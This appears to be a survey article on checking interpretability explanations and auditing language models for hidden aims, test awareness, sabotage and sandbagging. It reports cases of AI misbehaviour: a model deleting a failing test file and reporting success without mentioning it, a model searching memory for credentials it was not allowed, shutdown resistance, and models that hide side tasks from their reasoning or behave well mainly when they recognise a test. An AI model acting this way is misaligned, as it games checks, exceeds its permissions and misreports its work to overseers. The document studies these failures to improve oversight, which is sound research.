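A researcher who searches for failures and looks at the results before deciding whether to continue is no longer taking a simple random sample. Stopping as soon as the faithfulness score looks good tends to overstate the score, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks and whenever they stop.

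The tighter of the paper's two versions works like a gambling game. For every possible value $m$ of the true average score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that $m$ is wrong. After $n$ trials with scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ between 0 and 1, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of each bet, chosen from earlier results only. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher therefore rules out every $m$ at which it has reached 20, and the values that remain form the confidence interval.

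Asiaee tried this on circuits for the name-completion task, running GPT-2 small on an altered prompt, restoring the activations of some heads from the original prompt, and measuring how much of the original behaviour came back. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered an estimated 97%. The gambling method needed 102 trials to certify at least 90% recovery, while a simpler method needed 1,875. A circuit of only three name movers reached the same certificate in 110 trials. Those three heads are not a complete explanation, though, because their restored activations already contain the results of earlier heads' computations.

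The same framework lets a researcher concentrate on likely failures without distorting the average. Each trial is drawn either from the original distribution or from a search for such failures, and results that the search made more likely get less weight. For a compressed digit-recognition network that already matched the original well, this method increased the number of trials needed for certification from 64 to 131, though the search was more useful for finding failures.

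A certificate also applies only to the interventions it describes. When each of the compressed network's remaining units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the network's answers agreed with the original's 99% of the time, but when the chance was 50%, they agreed 69% of the time. Asiaee says the method makes an estimate reliable but can't show that the researcher measured the right thing.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

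An explanation can match a model's behavior on many familiar inputs and still fail on a new kind of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained to match 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To choose a closing bracket, the model uses its second layer's attention to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

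The researchers simplified the vectors that decide where this layer attends. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. With eight dimensions, it still failed at some depths just beyond the training range where the original succeeded. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost the finer information the network needed for harder cases.

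Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the network appear to generalise slightly better than it does. It made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position instead of spreading attention over several. The simplified model matched the original well on new patterns. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better.

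Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time preserved more of the predictions on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that helps to copy names from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the model's predictions for repeated names stayed the same 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. But they found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make a simplification less faithful.

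These models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The pattern has since appeared in a larger model, Gemma 2, where Smith and colleagues' probes on SAE reconstructions did noticeably worse only on unfamiliar requests.

### Sorting inputs by whether the explanation holds

Instead of reporting one average, a researcher can try to find out which inputs an explanation fits. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, do this in four steps:

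1. Keep only inputs that the network gets right, so that its own mistakes don't count against the explanation.
2. Find the activations that seem to hold the variable in question.
3. Link every two inputs for which swaps in both directions have the predicted effect, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links are present.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

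Pîslar and colleagues' combined models also divided up the inputs, but into lists that nobody could extend to new inputs. The classifier's output is more like a Reynolds number, because one can calculate it for each new input to decide whether the explanation applies.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The prompt lists ten facts like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a cup. One explanation is that the model remembers the position of the relevant fact and uses it to retrieve the answer. Only 24% of pairs of inputs passed the test overall. The inputs that fitted the explanation were mostly questions about the first three facts and the last one, and the explanation failed for facts in the middle of the list. When the researchers selected new inputs by position, swaps among them succeeded 90% of the time. Selecting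 inputs with a classifier that used SAE features instead raised this to 98%.

A poor fit can also reveal what an explanation is missing. In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate statements of the form "($A$ and $B$) or $C$". One set of activations seemed to hold the final answer, but only 78% of swaps worked. The inputs that fitted were mostly those where "$A$ and $B$" was false, so the answer depended on $C$ alone. The researchers saw from this that they needed a separate variable for "$A$ and $B$".

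In their third case, they examined activations in Llama-3.1-8B that were supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Swaps worked 14% of the time overall but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. The higher figure calls for caution, because a swap between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the language and would succeed even if the activations had nothing to do with language. A high score within a group is therefore informative only if some of the swaps should change the answer. They also tested the classifiers only on new inputs of the same general kind, so the classifiers may fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified models did.

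### Proxy models and their error terms

Some researchers build a more interpretable proxy model and study it in place of the original. They commonly do this by replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input using a few features from a large list. They can then trace how the features affect one another. Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from a proxy of this type.

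Transcoders are imperfect, so researchers usually add an error term to each one, equal to whatever it got wrong. With these terms, the proxy's output exactly matches the original's on the prompt under study. This match is not evidence of faithfulness, because the error terms would produce it however bad the transcoders were. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the error terms are also specific to one input, so the match doesn't carry over to other prompts.

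A fairer test is to remove the error terms and run the proxy on its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well each transcoder reproduces its layer from how well the whole proxy reproduces the model's predictions. Small errors in each layer can add up, so a good result on the first measure doesn't guarantee one on the second. Published results vary widely:

- In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the proxy for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same most likely next token as the original 98.7% of the time.
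- *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator without error terms. The new images kept the overall composition and style but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges.
- For a chess-playing transformer, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports only that each replacement layer explained more than 60% of the variance in the original layer's output.
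- *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one set of circuits built from SAE features, which researchers had interpreted in detail, had a faithfulness score of just 0.21. Removing some of the error terms severely disrupted the model.

These figures limit what a researcher can conclude from failing to find something. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found no circuits of a certain kind in the smallest model, and argues that the 98.7% agreement rules out a poor proxy as the reason. That agreement isn't enough to rule it out, because two networks can choose the same token by different methods. The proxy also disagreed with the original on 1.3% of tokens, or 130 in every 10,000, so it could fail to reproduce a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tokens and still score 98.7%.

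The result "we found no deception circuit in the proxy" covers only one search of one approximation of the model, on certain prompts. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and misses a deception circuit in the other 70%. They want researchers to state the coverage in the claim itself, for instance that they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. A null result is stronger evidence if the same search has found a deception mechanism deliberately trained into a similar model. It is also stronger if the proxy, run without error terms, behaves like the original on prompts where deception is likely.

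A positive finding is easier to check. If a feature in the proxy seems to cause an answer, the researcher can change that feature, make the corresponding change to the original network's activations, and see whether the answer changes in the same way in both. Barez and colleagues suggest treating the proxy as a causal abstraction of the original and testing this with interchange interventions, or training the proxy to pass such tests.

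### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because an explanation that fails one needs repair before the rest are worth running.

1. Compare the explanation's predictions with the network's outputs on ordinary inputs. This catches an explanation that gets the behaviour itself wrong.
2. Intervene on the variables in the explanation, and compare intermediate values as well as outputs. This catches a wrong mechanism that gives the right answers.
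3. Replace the omitted parts with activations from other real inputs, several at a time. This catches hidden causes and backup paths.
4. If the explanation came from a proxy, remove the error terms and repeat the key interventions in the original network. This catches mechanisms that exist only in the proxy, and behaviour that the proxy has lost.
5. Test kinds of input that played no part in building the explanation. This catches simplifications that work only under familiar conditions.
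6. Sort the inputs by whether the explanation holds, and try the sorting rule on new ones. This catches a respectable average that hides a whole class of failures.
7. Search for counterexamples, and report the number of random trials separately from the targeted ones. This catches some of the rare failures that random sampling would miss, and shows how rare a failure would have to be to escape the random trials.

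## Which level different safety questions need

A developer who wants to know why a model gave one odd answer can manage with a much narrower explanation than one who wants to rule out sabotage. The level of abstraction and the amount of checking depend on what the answer has to contain:

| Safety question | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|
| Why did the model do this once? | What made the difference in one episode |
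| Does it have a hidden aim? | An aim specific enough to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet |
| Does it behave well only because it recognises a test? | What it would do if it didn't recognise the test |
| Will the answer survive further training? | What training changes and what it leaves alone |
| Is a dangerous mechanism absent? | Something about every input and every part of the network |

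### Explaining a single action

The chain of thought and a few rewritten prompts were enough to explain Gemini's shutdown resistance. Internal methods can help when a model's own text doesn't account for what it did. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a triangle had an area of 24 cm² but kept writing 48, and at one point blamed a demon. Its chain of thought showed the conflict but not where the wrong answer came from. In the model's system card (February 2026), which reports tests of the model, Anthropic traced the "48" to a feature for saying 48 that was already active while the model read the problem. Training had mistakenly rewarded 48 for this problem, and the model had apparently memorised it.

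Two methods of describing a model's activations can give different descriptions of the same episode. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about grading. But an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, produced descriptions of a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features indicated rule-breaking but nothing about a grader, perhaps because the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. Anthropic didn't test whether the thoughts about a grader influenced the deletion, so we don't yet know whether they help explain it.

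A feature's label can also suggest the wrong cause. In another episode, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Both weakening and strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the search rarer, so the feature didn't simply promote the search, as its label suggests. Weakening it led the model to use ordinary methods instead, while strengthening it led the model to refuse the task as unsafe, so steering in only one direction would have given the wrong idea of what the feature does.

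### Searching for a hidden aim

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and people who don't know the aim try to find it. In a well-known game from 2025, the organisers trained a model to aim at reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The study behind the game also used two simple techniques: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue raw text without the usual chat format. Either can bring out knowledge that the model hides when it answers as an assistant. Some solutions relied on searching the training data, so the teams' success doesn't show that finding a hidden aim requires understanding a mechanism.

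In a different game that year, access to only a model's inputs and outputs (black-box access) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) used AI agents instead, one of which combined chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built on this with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The models learned the behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and had either milder or tougher training against confessing. An agent investigates each model 16 times per set of tools, makes ten guesses at the end of each run, and succeeds if any guess is right.

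| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus supplying the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best results, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the same tools did no better than chat.

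White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the tougher training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering hurt performance partly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

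These figures measure how well one agent, running on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5, used each tool, not how much information each level contains. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. An aim is a high-level description, and someone still has to infer it from the list of features. In another model, which is sceptical of AI regulation, SAE features did point the agent to the right topic, and its successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

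The advantage of black-box tools may depend on how readily the models reveal their biases or aims. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in a set of models and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and the success of a black-box audit. A model that never mentioned its aim would be much harder to audit with these tools.

The level of detail also matters when examining behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, with scores and a summary. A human auditor classified all five models correctly in two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because thousands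 of other conversations, many showing milder misbehaviour, obscured the clear cases. The auditor found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

### Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test

By 2025 Anthropic's models often said that a scenario looked like a test, and they rarely did anything harmful when they said this. Good test results might therefore overstate how well a model would behave in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

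Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a pre-release test that used 100 artificial scenarios in which the model had a motive and an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but in more than 80% it said that the scenario seemed to be a test. Discarding those runs and looking at the rest would work only if the model always said when it recognised a test.

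The researchers compared SAE features in an early post-training snapshot with those in the final model. Several features for fake or fictional material were among the ten whose activity had grown most on tests of misalignment. On the 100 scenarios, they measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have caused the growth.

They then chose 14 directions that might represent recognising a test. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the other described it as simply having a conversation. They subtracted one direction at a time, at every token. Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some also raised the rate of misaligned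 actions, to at most 8–9%, though most gave 1–5% or none.

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features of the same size as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of tests less than subtracting the chosen features did and produced no misaligned actions, so subtracting an arbitrary direction of that size doesn't explain the result. They also excluded garbled answers. The control is weaker for the four prompt-based directions because their sizes varied. The researchers had tuned the steering strength by hand to get large effects, and 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so a typical direction had a smaller effect.

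Recognising tests doesn't seem to explain all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over the older Sonnet 4, because steering Sonnet 4.5 to suppress that recognition didn't always bring back the older model's behaviour. In the 100 scenarios, the steered model's rate came close to Sonnet 4's, which was about 11%. But on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate from zero to only a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Steering had stronger effects on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that later training also improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

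Anthropic also ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each scenario without steering. Among the runs in which the model didn't mention a test, four of the features predicted which would be misaligned, but only slightly better than chance.

In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly followed harmful instructions and didn't pursue aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

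Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with better controls. For Claude Opus 4.6, the random directions also came from pairs of similar sentences, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Only one of the four test-related directions clearly increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero.

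Anthropic then checked whether steering had removed the recognition or only the mention of it. It used an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, on 50 random tokens from each answer in the blackmail test. Steering almost eliminated spoken recognition, but unspoken recognition remained fairly common. This measure may overestimate unspoken recognition, because an answer counted if the oracle mentioned a test for even one of the 50 tokens. If the oracle wrongly reported a test on 2% of tokens, it would flag $1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$ of answers that contained no recognition.

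In Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own everyday coding with the model, the figure was about 0.3%. Steering an early version again moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models, and its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

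### Taking the test question through the procedure

Anthropic's results are detailed enough to show how Falkenhainer and Forbus's search for the simplest sufficient model would work on a safety question, although Anthropic didn't use that search.

The query is whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well only because it recognises a test. "Behaves well" can mean that a classifier finds no misaligned action. "Because" asks what the model would do on the same prompt without the recognition. "Only" is too strict, since recognition could explain part of the good behaviour, so a better query is how large the difference is:

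$$\Delta = P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{recognition suppressed}) - P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{normal}).$$

"Recognises a test" is the difficult term. The model's own remarks and a direction in its activations can both serve as proxies for it, but neither is certain to match it.

The explanation must include the model's recognition that it is being tested, its remarks about being tested, and the action it takes. It must also include ethical caution and general competence, since steering might disturb either of them and produce the same result. In Anthropic's longer conversations, steering that reduced the remarks tended to increase bad behaviour. The recognition might cause both the remarks and the restraint, or the remarks themselves might restrain the model.

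The coarsest description to try is behaviour alone. A researcher could make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, and Anthropic recommends building such tests. But a rewritten scenario differs from the original in other ways, and the outputs can't show whether the model still silently recognises a test. The next coarsest description treats recognition as a single direction. It says nothing about attention heads or circuits, but it contains something to change, which is all that $\Delta$ requires. Written as a model fragment, it looks like this:

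- $I$: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 100 artificial scenarios.
- $A$: one direction carries the recognition and nothing else that affects the action; ignore how the network computes it.
- $O$: the final snapshot, with steering weak enough to keep the text coherent.
- $R$: suppressing the recognition raises misaligned actions from zero to at most 8–9%.

The research and financial tests gave different results, so they fall outside this validity range.

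The assumption $A$ needs two checks. The first is whether the direction carries all of the model's recognition that it is being tested. The oracle results for Opus 4.6 suggest that a similar direction didn't, and a researcher would have to repeat that check on Sonnet 4.5. If the direction fell short there too, the researcher could suppress several directions together, which is more detailed but still at the same level. The second, stronger check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in tests. Steering such a model should bring out the behaviour it was trained to show outside them.

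The other check is whether the direction carries anything else, which requires a finer description. If the direction mixes recognition of tests with ethical caution, subtracting it would raise misaligned actions even if recognition had no effect on them. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the text that activates the features seems to concern good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. More steering with the same direction won't help, since both explanations predict the same result. The researcher would have to split the direction into narrower features and subtract each separately. The original explanation would hold if subtracting the recognition features were enough to change the behaviour. If only the caution features changed it, the experiment would provide no evidence that recognizing tests affects behaviour.

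To train a model whose good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising that it is being tested, a developer needs to trace the circuit that leads from recognition to action. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand this mechanism, but a developer who would build more realistic tests regardless doesn't need to trace it.

### Whether an answer survives further training

A safety result applies to one snapshot of a model, which may later be trained further. That training can make an explanation's causal claims wrong even if its terms still apply. The SAE that Anthropic trained on one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 worked about as well on other snapshots, so Anthropic could follow the same features throughout post-training. But in Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training. A probe could therefore still detect a property correctly after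 that property had stopped affecting the model's behaviour.

Coarser methods gave clearer results. Anthropic took transcripts that ended just before a misaligned action and had both the pre-trained model and the final model continue them. Post-training had made cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions more common, and concealment and destructive actions slightly rarer. The researchers struggled to attribute these changes to particular features, but a plain text search of the training data sometimes found examples that had encouraged the behaviour.

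Neither method predicts what the next round of training will do. Predictions based on a model's character come closest, but they have exceptions. Audit methods can also stop working. In AuditBench, white-box tools went from helping to hindering audits when models were trained harder not to confess. For now, developers have to repeat the tests and recheck the audit tools after each round of training.

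### Claims of absence

One example is enough to show that a dangerous mechanism exists. To rule such mechanisms out, researchers would have to cover every input that might trigger one and every form one might take, which they can't currently do at any level of description.

Behavioural tests miss rare events. In Anthropic's example, a model inserts a security flaw about once in every million times it writes code, so testers would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic instead tested whether the model was capable of such a strategy. The model was told how many times it would be run and that 10% of the runs were tests, but not which ones. It had to produce a certain word at least once, but never in a test. Anthropic judged the risk negligible because none of the models it tried could do this over more than 1,000 runs, far fewer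 than in real use.

This is a good kind of argument for absence, because a model can't carry out a strategy that is beyond its abilities. But it covers only models that act at random, because one that waits for a particular cue doesn't need to control how often it acts. The argument also has to be made again for each model. With Opus 4.6, the test so clearly failed to bring out the model's real ability that Anthropic lost confidence in the result and had no replacement ready.

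A chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehavior is becoming weaker evidence that a model is behaving well. When Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task in secret, the task appeared in Opus 4.5's reasoning 74% of the time and in Opus 4.6's only 26% of the time.

Searches of the activations can find only what the tool can represent. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed during Sonnet 4.5's training, but warned that this didn't rule deception out. The case of the deleted test file in Mythos Preview shows why, because the SAE showed no sign of a grader that another tool detected on a tenth of the tokens. Finer descriptions don't yet solve this problem. A circuit covers only the behaviour that researchers traced, nobody can pick out an unknown mechanism from the weights, and proofs work only for tiny networks.

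Combining levels helps, but it can still miss subtle problems. To look for deliberate underperformance by Opus 4.6 on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts and found no explicit cases. It also compared snapshots of the model on around 200 tasks and found eight on which a later snapshot did worse. Six of these had ordinary explanations, and Anthropic considered the other two probably harmless but didn't fully understand them. On a separate biology test, suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested didn't change its scores. Anthropic still concluded that subtle underperformance "could easily go undetected".

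Events outside an audit can also change its conclusion. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit finds a problem that is really there. Suppose the chance of a hidden aim is $p$ before the audit, the audit would detect such an aim with probability $s$, and it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

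$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on average with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. If the prior probability $p$ is 10%, a clean result lowers it to about 5% at the first success rate and about 8% at the second. These figures may be too optimistic for an aim that arises by accident in ordinary training because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find. Nobody knows the success rate $s$ for behaviours that weren't planted.
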